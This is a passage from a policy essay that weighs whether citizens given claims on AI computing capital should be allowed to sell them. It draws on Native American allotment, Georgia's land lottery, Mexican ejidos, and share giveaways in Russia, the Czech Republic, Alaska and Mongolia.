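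Some people will sell despite a ban, and they will get a lower price because the buyer cannot enforce the deal in court and risks losing his money. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office examined companies that offered retirees a lump sum for their future pension payments, and found effective interest rates of roughly 27% to 46%. At 35%, Ana's 40 years of payments would bring her only about $14,300.

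In the Theoria article, Roemer recognised that poor citizens might secretly sell their coupons to rich ones. He wanted a regulator like the one that oversees American stock markets, and a national register of every coupon and share transaction. Courts would refuse to enforce agreements to hand over coupons or the income from them. He acknowledged that contracts made through another country might still be enforceable and would probably need regulating.

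A complete register would make hidden sales easier to find, but it would also show the government what everyone owned and when they bought or sold it. If the reason for giving Ana capital was to make her less dependent on officials, letting them watch everything she did with it would work against that purpose. The kind of credential Adler and colleagues describe would protect her privacy but make it much harder to notice one buyer using thousands of people's claims.

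Even accurate checks would flag many innocent people at this scale. Suppose that 3 million of a country's 300 million holders have secretly sold their claims. A check that flags 90% of the sellers and 1% of everyone else would identify 2.7 million sellers and almost 3 million innocent people. Some of these innocent people would be disabled or elderly people whose relatives manage their money, which can look like a sale. If the government stopped payments before investigating, millions of people would lose income they might be unable to replace.

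Refusing to enforce sales of the claim requires much less surveillance. A Social Security recipient who has promised her benefits to a lender can generally have the next payment sent to a different bank account, and the lender cannot sue her for the benefits. The risk that a seller will do this discourages buyers, so nobody has to monitor how recipients spend their money.

This protection works only if the seller is free to use it. If the buyer is a violent partner or a moneylender who threatens her family, she may keep handing over the payments even though the law is on her side. Occasional private interviews might help her more than a transaction register would, but officials would have to speak to every holder in person, and some victims would still be too frightened to tell them.

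## What happened to land given to individuals

No country has given its citizens AI chips, but governments have often divided land among individuals. The United States barred many Native Americans from selling the plots it assigned to them. The state of Georgia let the winners of a land lottery sell immediately, and Mexico gave families fields they could keep only if they farmed them. Economists have followed the results for decades, and in the American case for more than a century.

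### Dividing up the reservations

Before the 1880s, Native American nations generally owned their land in common. Local groups could use the land and trade their use rights with other members, but could not sell it to outsiders, according to ICT's *How US allotment policy devastated Native lands*. The Cherokee and Creek executed some leaders who sold land without permission.

The General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act, let the president divide reservations into private allotments. A head of household received 160 acres, and a single adult or an orphan received 80. The tribes already owned the land, and nobody on an allotted reservation could opt out. Reformers hoped private property would assimilate Native Americans, while speculators and local politicians wanted land for white settlers (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020, *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*). Theodore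 Roosevelt called the Act "a mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass".

The reformers expected speculators to go after the new plots, so the Act delayed the right to sell. The federal government would hold each plot in trust for 25 years, keeping the legal title while the allottee (the person assigned the plot) could use the land. During that time, she could not sell or mortgage the plot and owed no property tax on it. She would then receive full title, known as fee simple.

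Congress soon began to make exceptions. From 1902, heirs could sell land they had inherited. The Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior end a trust early for anyone he considered "competent and capable of managing his or her affairs". Ending the trust removed the bans on selling and borrowing and the exemption from tax at once.

Much depended on the local agent of the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency that ran the reservations. *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households* (Dippel and Frye, 2019) describes how families had to prove their competence to get full title. Some apparently tried to do so by attending church or wearing what officials regarded as civilised dress. If Ana needed an official's permission to sell her claim, that official would gain power over the rest of her life too.

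Other allottees received full title without asking for it and then owed tax on the land. In 1934 the Indian Reorganization Act ended allotment and indefinitely extended the trust on the remaining plots, along with a ban on selling them that Congress had designed to last 25 years.

### Where 90 million acres went

Native American land fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. Most of the lost land was never allotted to individuals, so the decline doesn't prove that people given property will sell it. Once officials had assigned the plots on a reservation, they declared the rest "surplus", and the government took it over or opened it to settlers. The foundation says the surplus on many reservations included the most productive land, and the National Archives notes that tribes were often underpaid.

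The breakdown below uses figures from the Native Lands Advocacy Project's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations*, which draws on an official 1935 report. The last loss is the total minus the other losses.

| | Million acres |
|---|---|
| Native American land in 1887 | 138 |
| "Surplus" land that tribes ceded | 38 |
| "Surplus" land opened to settlers | 22 |
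| Land lost from individual allotments | about 26 to 30 |
| Native American land in 1934 | 48 to 52 |

There is a range because Wilson's *Indian Land Problems* counts 52.1 million acres in 1934 rather than the usual 48 million. By either count, the government's disposal of surplus land accounts for at least two-thirds of the loss.

Officials supervised sales of only about 3.7 million acres while land was still in trust or passing to heirs. Owners must therefore have lost most of the other land lost from allotments after they received full title, by selling it, defaulting on a mortgage or failing to pay their taxes. The totals do not separate these causes, and they may also count as lost some land that families still owned outright.

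Officials at the time widely expected people with full title to lose their land within a few years. The superintendent of the Omaha reservation reported that only 13% of them used it productively and that 80% had "little or nothing to show for their lands". He judged productive use by his own standard, so his percentages are weak evidence of whether people had sold foolishly. Some may have had to sell, because a family that lived mainly on what it grew might have had no cash to pay the tax. Ana would be in the same position if the government taxed the value of her shares each year and they paid no dividend.

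The sale ban kept plots in families' names. Wilson recorded about 17.6 million acres still held as allotments in 1934, out of nearly 41 million the government had allotted. But families who kept the title did not always control the land. Congress allowed leases from 1891 if "age or other disability" kept the owner from farming, and officials counted being an unmarried woman as a disability. Congress loosened the rule further in 1894, and leasing rose sharply. By 2017, non-Native farmers were collecting 87% of the farm revenue on 75 reservations, though this probably reflects past land sales as well as leases.

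### What the permanent ban did to the land

Because the 1934 law stopped the conversions partway through, neighbouring plots with similar soil ended up under different rules. Dippel and colleagues matched ownership records to satellite images taken between 1974 and 2012. Their data covered about 91,000 plots, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Property rights, land use and economic development* (2023). They compared each plot only with others in the same two-mile square, where they found no significant differences in elevation, ruggedness or soil quality.

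In the latest version of the study, Dippel and colleagues report that plots with full title were 13% more likely to have buildings or other development and had 35% more land under cultivation.

The link between full title and land use is hard to explain merely by agents giving title to the best farmers, whose descendants went on farming well. Dippel and colleagues tested this explanation using differences in when people were born. People born later generally received their plots later, so they had less time to gain full title before 1934. Each year of delay lowered the chance by about 1.8 percentage points. When Dippel and colleagues used this accident of timing to predict who got full title, the estimated effect on land use roughly doubled.

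Credit was one reason for the difference. A bank will not normally accept land as security if it cannot seize and sell it. When banks opened on or near a reservation, development increased about five times as much on saleable plots as on trust plots. Farm size also mattered. An efficient farm in a dry region may need far more than 160 acres, and saleable plots were more often part of a farm that covered several plots.

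In 1974 the two kinds of plot were equally developed. A gap opened over the following decades, as reservation economies moved from farming towards manufacturing, tourism and services. This matters for any claim meant to last a lifetime, because a ban that seems to do little economic harm when the government imposes it can do serious harm once the best use of the asset changes.

Dippel and colleagues also roughly estimated that full title would add $973 to $4,765 an acre to the value of trust land, or $156,000 to $762,000 for a 160-acre plot. They worked out how much more valuable heavily used land was just outside reservations in Montana, Washington and Utah, then applied that premium to the difference in land use between trust land and land held with full title.

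These dollar figures are less reliable than the satellite results. The highest comes from a gain of only 2.6% on land assessed at about $183,000 an acre, which sounds more like house plots than 160 acres of grazing land. That figure also leaves out what owners would spend on buildings and cultivation. An earlier draft put the gain at $4,000 to $15,000 an acre, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Ownership Structure of Tribal Land Exacts a Multibillion-Dollar Penalty*, so the estimate is sensitive to the method.

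A bigger limitation is that satellites show how people use land, not who receives the money. If an allottee sold her plot cheaply in 1915 and the buyer's grandchildren now run a prosperous farm on it, the study counts that as a benefit of full title, even though the sale may have been a disaster for her family. Similarly, Ana's claim might produce more after she sells it to an investor, and the sale might still leave her poorer.

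A free market in land can also fail to put it to its best use. In *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States*, Smith (2026) compared places where a government land formula happened to create more concentrated ownership with places where it created less. Concentration reduced modern land values by 4.5% and fixed capital, such as buildings, by 23%. Smith argues that large owners relied on tenants who paid with a share of the crop, which gave neither side much reason to invest. If unrestricted sales left a few people owning most of the land, some of the gains from selling could disappear.

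Dippel and colleagues also looked at land that tribes still owned in common. People used this land slightly more than they used individual trust plots, but the difference was barely detectable. Development on it grew about as fast as on saleable land. Individual ownership without the right to sell therefore seems to have done no better than common ownership, and perhaps worse.

They think either full title or a return to tribal control would be an improvement, and that each tribe should choose. Tribal leaders are divided, because outsiders could buy land held with full title, which would shrink the tribe's territory further. *Transforming Property* criticizes the recurring idea that freely saleable private land would solve reservations' economic problems.

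### Hundreds of owners for one plot

The sale ban did further damage each time an owner died. If she left no will, her heirs each inherited an equal share of the whole plot rather than a separate piece of it. On an ordinary farm, one heir could borrow money to buy out the others, or they could sell the farm and divide the proceeds, but heirs to trust land could do neither. Wills would have helped, but the law prohibited allottees from making them until 1913, and few people wrote them for some time afterwards.

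The number of owners per plot grew with each generation. The average trust plot now has 13 owners. One 40-acre tract on the Lake Traverse reservation had 439 owners in 1987 and earned $1,080 a year. A third of the owners received less than five cents a year each, and the largest share paid $82.85. Because a lease generally needed every owner's agreement, one heir's refusal could stop anyone from using the land. Dippel and colleagues found less cultivation on trust plots whose first owners had probably died early, which gave the ownership more time to split. They found no such pattern on plots with full title.

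Suppose Ana's claim pays $5,000 a year, and she and each of her descendants divide their share equally among three children. After four generations, 81 people would each receive about $62 a year. Paying them all would be a nuisance, but a computer could do it. The division would cause much more trouble if the claim included the right to shut down a machine and all 81 had to agree on when to exercise that right.

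Roemer's coupon scheme avoids this problem because holdings return to the state at death. Another solution is for people to own shares in a company that owns the asset, so that a majority can decide what to do with it. Congress tried roughly this for Alaska Natives in 1971.

### Trust accounts and the Cobell case

Since the government held title to trust land, it managed the leases. It collected payments for grazing, timber, oil and minerals and was supposed to pass them on through accounts in the owners' names. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a landowner from the Blackfeet reservation in Montana, sued on behalf of about 500,000 Native Americans, arguing that the government had not paid the owners all it owed them.

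The case lasted 14 years and ended in a settlement. According to the Native Lands Advocacy Project, the government withheld and destroyed evidence, and the court held the Interior Department in contempt. Most of the settlement money, $1.9 billion, went to buying fractional shares of land and returning them to tribes, rather than to compensating account holders.

Nobody disputed that Cobell and the others owned their interests in the land, and the sale ban had kept speculators from buying those interests. But the owners could not easily find out what their land had earned or change managers. If the law forbids Ana to sell her claim, it should at least give her independent accounts and let her change managers.

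### Georgia's land lottery

In 1832 the state of Georgia gave away land by lottery. Winners could sell it immediately and did not have to live on it or farm it. Nearly every eligible man entered, and winning did not depend on wealth, skill or family, so economists can estimate how the land affected winners by comparing them with losers in later years.

Georgia gave away land that belonged to the Cherokee Nation in a draw that only white Georgians could enter. *Would Your Life Be Any Different*, an article in Kennesaw State University's student newspaper, The KSU Sentinel, recounts that this included the area around what is now the university. The Cherokee law against selling land without national permission did not stop the giveaway because it bound Cherokees, not Georgia. Federal troops began driving the Cherokee from their homes in 1838.

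Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Up from Poverty?*, searched the 1850 census, taken 18 years after the draw, for the men who had been eligible for it. Winners were richer than non-winners on average, by close to the median wealth of the time. So the typical winner had not squandered his prize, even though he had the right to sell it.

The gains were uneven, however. Winning mostly moved men from the middle of the wealth distribution towards the top, while the proportion who were poor hardly changed. Some poor winners may have sold quickly and spent the money, and others may have invested it badly. Either way, a valuable asset that they were free to sell did not lift many men out of poverty for good, and Ana most needs lasting security. This is a better argument for restricting sales of at least part of her claim than the fear that everybody would waste it.

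A later study by Bleakley and Ferrie found that winners had more children but that those children grew up no wealthier, according to *The Long Run Effects of Parental Wealth Shocks on Children* (2024). The 2024 paper itself examined American homesteaders who turned out to have oil under their land. Their children got no more education than other homesteaders' children, though they were three percentage points more likely to live in a city.

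In the 19th century, a winner's son could earn a living by working. If AI had taken over most jobs, a child whose parents had sold their claim might have nothing to fall back on. To protect such children, a government would have to give every generation new claims rather than rely on parents to pass theirs on.

Georgia's lottery winners did far better with saleable land than many allottees did, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the right to sell. The winners were white men in a state run by and for white men. The allottees had lost most of their nation's land and lived under federal agents, and many received full title because an official decided they should. The same legal right was worth much less to them because they had so little power to use it on good terms.

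### Mexico's ejidos

After its revolution, Mexico distributed much of its farmland to rural communities called ejidos. A family in an ejido had the right to farm a plot but not to sell it, and kept that right by continuing to use the land. A farmer who left for the city therefore risked losing the family's main asset.

A 1992 reform removed this condition. Between 1993 and 2006, a programme called Procede gave farmers certificates of ownership. It eventually covered about half of Mexico's territory, according to *Mexico's land certification program* by Gonzalez-Navarro, de Janvry and Sadoulet. Farmers with certificates could rent or sell their land within the ejido, and each community decided whether to let members sell to outsiders.

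de Janvry, Emerick and colleagues (2015), in *Delinking Land Rights from Land Use*, used the programme's gradual rollout to measure its effects. Households that received certificates became 28% more likely to have a member who had migrated. If 20 in every 100 households would otherwise have had a migrant, for example, about 26 would have one after certification. The amount of land under cultivation changed little, because the remaining farmers combined plots into larger farms.

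Gonzalez-Navarro and colleagues found that the programme moved faster where the work was easier and where farmers wanted certificates, so places that received them early may have differed from the rest. Still, the explanation is plausible, because people who had stayed to protect their land could now leave without losing it.

Mexico's old system banned people from selling their land and also required them to use it. The migration result is mainly evidence about the requirement to use it. A government could forbid Ana to sell her claim without making her do anything to keep it. But it would repeat Mexico's mistake if it cancelled her claim when she moved abroad, or if it gave her computing hours that she lost unless she used them herself. To keep her allotment, she might stay when she would be better off abroad, or run pointless jobs on the chips.

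Dippel and colleagues suggest Mexico's rule on sales as a model for reservations. Owners could sell to one another, while the tribe would decide whether to admit outside buyers. Several Native nations had similar arrangements before allotment. A country could similarly keep out foreign investors by letting people sell AI claims only to fellow citizens, but it would still need to limit how much any one citizen could buy.

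### How far land resembles computing power

Individually owned plots of land and AI chips have some of the same problems. Both are often more productive when combined with others, as in a large farm or a data centre. Owners who cannot sell them or use them as collateral have trouble borrowing to improve them. Owners also tend to end up letting someone else operate the asset in return for payments, so honest accounts are essential.

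An allottee's great-grandchildren can inherit the same 160 acres, but chips need replacing every few years, so a ban on sales would have to let Ana, or whoever manages her claim, trade in old hardware. Division among heirs would be a problem only if the manager kept renewing the claim.

Land also stays where it is. An owner can walk to her field and see whether a tenant has planted it, but Ana could not tell by looking at a data centre which jobs her chip was running or what customers had paid. An operator could move profitable work to other machines, even in another country, and report that her chip had stood idle. Landowners, however, cannot move their land out of reach of a government that wants to seize it, as happened with Cherokee land.

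The most important difference between land and AI capacity may be that people can work land themselves. The economic historian Leonard Carlson found that before allotment, the area Native people farmed per person had been growing by more than 10% a year on 18 of 33 reservations. A family with no bank loan and no tenant could still plant crops, keep animals and live on its plot. If the operator cut the power to Ana's chip, she could not make it produce anything, even if her title were secure.

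## What happened to company shares given to citizens

Company shares avoid the deadlock among heirs that left many Native American plots unused, but shareholders depend on the people who run the company. Four governments have given shares to large numbers of citizens, with very different rules about selling them.

| | What people received | Could they sell? | Who ended up in control | What holders gained |
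|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1992–94 | A voucher to exchange for shares | Yes, at once | Mostly company managers | A few dollars if they sold the voucher, and often little if they kept shares |
| Czech Republic, 1992–95 | Points to bid for shares | Not the points, but the shares they bought | Managers of investment funds | Shares with a high book value and very low dividends |
| Alaska Natives, from 1971 | Usually 100 shares in a regional corporation | No | Boards that Native shareholders elect | Anything from almost nothing to $50,000 in a single payment |
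| Mongolia, from 2011 | 1,072 shares in a coal company | Only to the state | The state | Dividends for five years' profits |

### Russia's vouchers

From October 1992, every Russian could collect a voucher for a token fee of 25 roubles. People could bid it for shares in a state company, hand it to an investment fund or sell it for cash. The voucher's price ranged from roughly $4 to $20 before the programme ended in mid-1994.

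Managers and workers had first claim on the shares. Under the option that most companies chose, these insiders could buy 51% of the voting shares at a price based on old accounts, and inflation had made that price extremely low. In *Kremlin Capitalism* (1997), Blasi, Kroumova and Kruse estimated that insiders held about 65% of the average privatised company in 1994. Workers held more of these shares than managers did, but they risked their jobs if they voted against the director.

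Voucher funds were supposed to give outsiders more influence. About 500 funds gathered 23.2% of all vouchers, but their stake in the privatised companies was only roughly 6%, according to galbithink's *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*. A fund could not own more than 20% of any company. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski's *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms* surveyed 148 funds with shares in about 5,000 companies and found that the funds had little influence because insiders dominated. The Moscow Times' *Voucher Funds Lost in Sell-Off Shuffle* reported that many funds ended up with "deadbeat stocks" and traded for short-term profits to survive.

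An outside shareholder could lose much of her stake without selling anything. Suppose she owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and the managers issue another 100 to their friends for almost nothing. She still has 10 shares, but they now represent 5% of the company instead of 10%. A ban on selling shares would not have prevented this.

Sometimes the new shareholders did hold managers to account. At the truck maker ZiL, they complained about receiving no dividend, and the new board then fired the long-time director and approved a plan to cut up to 20,000 jobs (The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*). Supporters of the programme also argued that it was the best one politically available, because managers and workers could have blocked a plan that gave them less. This argument is plausible, although some of its best-known advocates had an interest in defending the programme.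 Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny disclosed in *Voucher privatization* (1994) that the paper drew on their work as advisers between 1991 and 1993.

ZiL seems not to have been typical. *The Productivity Effects of Privatization* (Brown, Earle and Telegdy, 2006) covers nearly all the originally state-owned manufacturing firms in four countries, and adjusts for the possibility that better firms were privatised first. Privatisation raised productivity by about 15% in Romania, 8% in Hungary and 2% in Ukraine, but lowered it by 3% in Russia. The Russian figure covers every method of privatisation, so it does not isolate the effect of vouchers.

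The most notorious deals behind the fortunes of Russia's oligarchs came after the vouchers, though many people blame the vouchers for them. In the loans-for-shares scheme of 1995, the government borrowed from a few banks and pledged its stakes in large oil and metals companies as security. When it did not repay, the banks mostly sold the stakes to themselves or their associates, in auctions that ordinary voucher holders had no part in.

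### How Czech funds gained control without buying anyone out

Czechoslovakia also used vouchers, and the Czech Republic completed the programme after the country split in 1993. An adult could pay 1,000 crowns, about a week's wages, for a book of 1,000 points and use them to bid for shares. The first wave included 1,491 companies. The shares on offer had a book value of 300 billion crowns, or about 35,000 crowns for each of the roughly 8.5 million people who took part.

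Nobody could sell the points, but people could hand them to an investment fund in return for shares in the fund. Most people didn't know how to value a company, so this was a sensible choice. Some funds also made extravagant promises. Harvard Capital and Consulting, a Prague firm with no connection to the university, offered people more than 10,000 crowns for their fund shares after a year and a day. That was ten times what a voucher book cost, but less than a third of the average book value of the shares the vouchers could buy.

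The funds gathered 72% of the points in the first wave, and *Investment Privatization* (2002) counts 264 registered funds. But by 1996, about 15 funds owned two-thirds of all shares on the Prague Stock Exchange, according to IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996). This is the clearest historical example of capture, because millions of people kept their property while a small number of fund managers decided how to vote it.

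Banks ran many of the largest funds, and the state still owned much of those banks. Transitions Online concluded that the newly privatised companies "may not be so private after all". A bank could also lend to a company in which its own fund held shares. This gave the bank a reason to keep the company borrowing when the shareholders might have preferred to close it.

Some managers went further and stripped assets from the companies, which Czechs called tunnelling. Suppose a fund owns 20% of a company, and the fund's manager persuades the board to sell a building worth 100 million crowns to his private firm for 40 million. The company loses 60 million, and the fund's investors bear 12 million of that loss. If the manager's yearly fee is 2% of the fund's assets, it falls by only 240,000 crowns, while his private firm gains 60 million.

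Investors could not make a fund buy back their shares at the value of its assets, so they had to sell to someone else to get out, usually at a steep discount. Around 1996, several funds also escaped the rules for investment funds by turning themselves into ordinary holding companies. Viktor Kožený, founder of the Harvard funds, moved abroad, and in 2010 a Prague court convicted him in his absence of fraud over the funds' assets.

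*Investment Funds in Mass Privatization* (1997), a World Bank note on Russia and the Czech Republic, called the evidence on the funds discouraging. The funds had either failed to make their companies more valuable or withheld the gains from their investors. Dividends were "extremely low" in both countries.

Research on company performance is more mixed. Claessens and Djankov (1999) studied 706 firms from 1992 to 1997 in *Ownership Concentration and Corporate Performance in the Czech Republic* and found higher profits and labour productivity where ownership was more concentrated. This suggests that combining scattered shares into large blocks improved performance, though better firms may also have attracted larger owners. In *Ownership and the Temptation to Loot*, Cull, Matesova and Shirley (2002) found that voucher-privatised companies did worse than firms with concentrated owners, and thought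 looting was part of the reason. The two findings are compatible because large owners have more reason to improve a company if their profit comes mainly from its shares rather than from side deals.

Vouchers also moved property out of state ownership quickly. *Privatizing the Czech Republic* (Mladek, 1995) reports that private firms produced more than half of the country's output by the end of the first wave in June 1993. *Methods of Privatization and Economic Growth in Transition Economies* (Bennett, Estrin and Urga, 2007) compared post-communist countries and found that mass privatisation was the only method associated with significantly faster growth. That is a serious point in favour of vouchers as economic policy, but it is less useful to somebody like Ana, because an economy can grow while the managers of her fund keep her share of the gains.

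### Alaska's unsaleable shares

Congress tried to avoid a repeat of allotment when it passed the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971. The act extinguished Alaska Natives' land claims in exchange for about 44 million acres and $962.5 million, and put both into new corporations instead of dividing the land among families. Nearly 80,000 people received shares, usually 100 each in a regional corporation, and many also received shares in a village corporation. These corporations are separate from the Alaska Permanent Fund, a state fund that pays a dividend to residents whether or not they are Native.

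Shareholders can leave this stock to heirs and give it to certain relatives, but they cannot sell or pledge it. Creditors cannot seize it, even in bankruptcy. The ban was due to end after 20 years, but according to *Issuing New Stock in Ancsa Corporations*, Native leaders persuaded Congress to change the law before the deadline. They feared that outsiders would buy the shares and, through them, the land.

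Under the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 100-241* (1988), the ban on selling shares continues at each corporation until its shareholders vote to end it. According to a critique in the Reagan Library's files, Congress had promised people the right to sell for fair value from 1991, and was now withdrawing that right unless shareholders went through "extremely complex" and burdensome voting procedures. Ending the ban is hard because it takes a majority of all the votes that exist, not just of those cast. If holders of 60% of the votes took part, about 83% of them would have to agree.

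No corporation appears to have lifted its ban. Shareholders may want to keep the corporations Native, or the required vote may be too hard to win, and the lack of a successful vote doesn't show which. Under the U.S. Code, if a vote to end the ban fails, shareholders who supported it may demand that the corporation buy their shares, but only if shareholders approved that option at the same vote.

The law also treats income and votes separately. According to PolicyRisk's summary, under one of the ways the law allows stock to become saleable, an owner who is neither Native nor a descendant of a Native would have no vote. A shareholder could then raise money by selling to an outsider without giving the buyer any control. The price would probably be lower, because the buyer would be relying on directors he could not help to elect.

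Even if shareholders are banned from selling their shares, the corporation can still sell its land or lose it to a bank. Congress therefore also shielded undeveloped land from property tax and most creditors. Without that protection, the corporation might have lost its land even though shareholders kept all their shares.

The ban did not make the corporations well run, either. Colt (2001) calculated in *Alaska Natives and the "New Harpoon"* that the regional corporations together lost roughly four-fifths of their original cash in business ventures between 1973 and 1993. The Bering Straits corporation filed for bankruptcy in 1986. Cook Inlet Region, by contrast, sold telecommunications investments and in 2000 paid $500 a share, or $50,000 to someone with the original 100 shares. A person's return depended heavily on where her family came from, and she could not exchange shares in a weak corporation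 for shares in a stronger one.

Revenue sharing reduces these differences. Each of the 12 regional corporations with land must share 70% of its net revenue from timber and minerals among all 12, in proportion to their shareholder numbers. If a corporation with a tenth of the shareholders earns $100 million from a mine, it keeps $30 million and gets back $7 million of the $70 million it shares. The corporations spent years in court over what counted as revenue before settling in 1982. A similar rule could protect people who held claims on different AI companies, but it would invite the same dispute, since a company would gain by labelling its AI income as something else.

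The hardest problem has been how to include children born after the shares were issued. Only Natives alive on 18 December 1971 received shares, so anyone born later could get them only by inheritance or gift. Shareholders can now vote to issue new stock to younger people, and several corporations have done so. But each new share reduces the payment on existing shares. If 10,000 people each receive $1,000 a year and they admit 8,000 children on equal terms, each person's payment falls to about $556.

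Corporations can reduce the conflict by giving younger members weaker shares. The U.S. Code lets them issue stock that carries few or no votes, or that ends when its owner dies. Disputes over who counts as Native add to the difficulty. The original rule generally required one-quarter Native ancestry, and Alaska Business' *Alaska Native Special Section* reports that some people with less Native ancestry still wrongly believe they cannot vote. A country giving out AI claims could avoid most of these problems by promising from the start to give each newborn a share and setting aside enough capital to do so.

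### Mongolia's coal shares

Of the four schemes, Mongolia's comes closest to giving everyone equal shares in a single important industry. In 2011 the government promised each of 2,796,341 citizens 536 shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state coal company, according to *Altankhuyag* (2011), an interview with the deputy premier in charge. The government later raised the allotment to 1,072. Citizens could not sell their shares until the mine had roads, power, a processing plant and steady exports.

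In May 2012, weeks before a parliamentary election, Mongolia's government made an exception for itself and offered to buy back each person's shares for one million tögrög, then worth about $760. According to a Financial Times report republished by Assa.mn, more than half the country chose the cash, at a cost of about $1 billion. Khaidav, a retired teacher, planned to build a wooden house with the money.

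The government actually paid much less, and the amount varied by group. According to The UB Post's *Cabinet to buy back Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi shares from the public*, about 322,000 pensioners and disabled people had received the full million tögrög each, or 322 billion in total. About 278,000 students had received 138 billion, or roughly half a million each. For another 615,000 people, the government had paid only small health insurance contributions.

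Another offer opened on 13 June 2016, 16 days before the next election. Citizens could sell 323 of their shares for 300,000 tögrög, almost exactly the same price per share as in 2012. The prime minister denied any electoral motive, but he also stressed that only the cabinet had the right to buy, and a sole buyer can choose both the price and the date.

The company had little to distribute at first, because coal prices fell and it was in debt. It has since paid dividends on its profits for 2019 and for every year from 2022 to 2025, an official at Mongolia's securities depository told the public broadcaster (МҮОНРТ, *Ж.Амарсайхан*, 2026). Each full holding earned 285,000 tögrög for 2023, or 256,000 after tax (AKIpress, *Citizens of Mongolia to receive Erdenes Tavantolgoi 2023 dividend in April*, 2024), and the same pre-tax amount for 2024 (Mongolian Stock Exchange, 2025). The payment for 2025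 fell to 63,242 tögrög after tax (Oyun-Erdene, *ETT to payout 2025 dividends to shareholders by April 30*, 2026), or about $18 at September's exchange rate.

Pensioners who sold in 2012 may have made the better choice. Od, in *Shares are of real value only when they can be traded*, put the after-tax return on Mongolian bank deposits at 11% around 2020. At that rate, a million tögrög saved in 2012 would have grown to about 4.3 million by 2026. Someone who kept her shares has a holding the government still values at about a million tögrög, plus roughly 640,000 tögrög in pre-tax dividends for the last three years and whatever she received for 2019 and 2022. Most sellers probably spent the money, but a teacher who put it toward a new house gained a lasting asset.

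Citizens have had little control over the company. The state owned about 85% of it in 2018, according to Gogo.mn, so it could outvote all other shareholders. In September 2026, the prime minister proposed taking 1.5 trillion tögrög of the company's profit as a dividend for the state, to pay for higher pensions. Shuud.mn's *Н.УЧРАЛ* (2026) warned that taking so much could leave the company short of money to invest and pay its debts. Citizen shareholders would bear part of that cost, and those too young for a pension would wait longest to benefit from the increase.

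For 15 years, citizens could not even inherit the shares, and more than 135,000 holders had died by the time the government allowed inheritance in June 2026. In November, the prime minister said that people should be able to bequeath, give away and trade their shares as they would a house, and the company plans to list on the stock exchange in the first half of 2027 (МҮОНРТ's *Төрийн өмчит компаниудын ногдол ашгийг иргэдэд хүртээх бодлого үр дүнгээ өгч эхэлж* (2026)).

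Some evidence hints at what people will do then. Gogo.mn (2025) reported that when the government asked holders in February 2025 how they wanted their dividend, 243,000 of the first 256,000 to answer chose cash over a savings fund or a donation. But people who want a dividend in cash may not want to sell their shares. Od describes two rural districts where a mining company gave residents shares they could sell, and a stock exchange official saw little inclination to sell them. Those shares were worth only 65 million tögrög in total, so residents had little to gain by selling.

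Shares might have limited how much politicians could promise, since a company cannot keep paying dividends it has not earned. *Resources-to-Cash* (Yeung and Howes, 2015) examines Mongolia's separate programme of cash payments from mining revenue. The payments reduced poverty, but parties had competed over their size, and at times they exceeded mineral revenue and forced the government to borrow. The share buy-backs again tempted politicians to promise too much, because the state could pay voters before the mine had made a profit.

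### What a ban on sales would have changed

A ban on selling would have changed some of these outcomes. Russians who sold their vouchers for a few dollars would have kept a claim to company shares, and managers could not have increased their holdings by buying their workers' shares. Alaska's ban kept the corporations Native-owned. In Mongolia, people were able to sell, and so lost their later dividends, only because the state had exempted itself from the ban.

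A ban on selling would not have prevented the Czech losses. Citizens already could not sell their voucher points, and they lost control by handing them to a fund. If the law had also stopped them from selling their fund shares, they could not have escaped a bad manager even at a discount. A ban might have stopped outsiders from cheaply buying control of a fund to strip its assets, but the original managers did not need to buy control.

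*Coase versus the Coasians* (Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, 2001) compares Poland's strict stock market regulation with the Czech Republic's hands-off approach. Poland's market grew quickly and companies used it to raise money, while the Czech market stagnated. With only two countries, other differences could explain part of this. For example, Prague's exchange had taken on hundreds of voucher companies that were never suited to public trading. Still, investors could sell their shares in both countries, so the right to sell can't easily explain the contrast, which fits the view that weak investor protection caused much of the damage.

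This is a problem for Roemer's coupon economy, which relies on mutual funds. His rules would stop a rich person from buying Ana's coupons, but they would not by themselves stop her fund's manager from selling a data centre to his brother for half its value. Several proposals for sharing AI wealth would also put a fund or trust between citizens and the companies.

Letting Ana move her money to another fund at full value would help, but perhaps not enough. In the earlier example, the manager's private firm gained 60 million crowns from one deal. If he charged 2% a year to run a fund worth a billion crowns, he would earn 20 million a year. Even if every investor left as soon as they found out about the deal, he would lose less in fees than his firm had gained, unless he had expected to keep the fund for at least three more years. A fund would also need someone independent to approve any sale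 to its manager's relatives or businesses, and a court that could make him return the money.

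## Whether a government can take the claim back

A court can make a fund manager return stolen money, but it may be much less use to Ana if the government wants her claim, because the government can often change the law the court applies. How much a judge could help her depends on the claim's legal form. The table lists these forms roughly from weakest to strongest and mostly follows American law.

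| Legal form | How a government can cut or end it | What Ana could ask a court to order |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget decision | Vote a smaller sum | Payment of whatever the legislature approved this year |
| Ordinary statute | Amend or repeal the statute | Payment of what the current statute gives her, and a fair hearing if officials stop it |
| Contract with the state | Break the contract, or pass a law cancelling it | Money for her loss |
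| Private property | Take it for a public purpose and pay for it | Its market value, and occasionally its return |
| Constitutional right | Amend the constitution | Cancellation of the law that breached the right |

Even a strong right may be worth little if the remedy is weak. In 1933 Congress cancelled the clauses in government bonds that promised repayment in gold. John Perry, who held a $10,000 bond, sued for about $16,900, the value of the gold in devalued dollars. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court agreed that Congress had broken a binding promise but awarded him nothing beyond the bond's $10,000 face value, because he had not shown that he was worse off.

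### Alaska's dividend

The Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend, combines the strongest of these forms with the weakest. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution so that at least a quarter of Alaska's oil royalties and certain other mineral revenue would go into the fund. The legislature cannot spend this principal without another amendment, which needs two-thirds of each house and a majority of voters. But investment earnings go into a separate account, which the legislature can spend by an ordinary vote.

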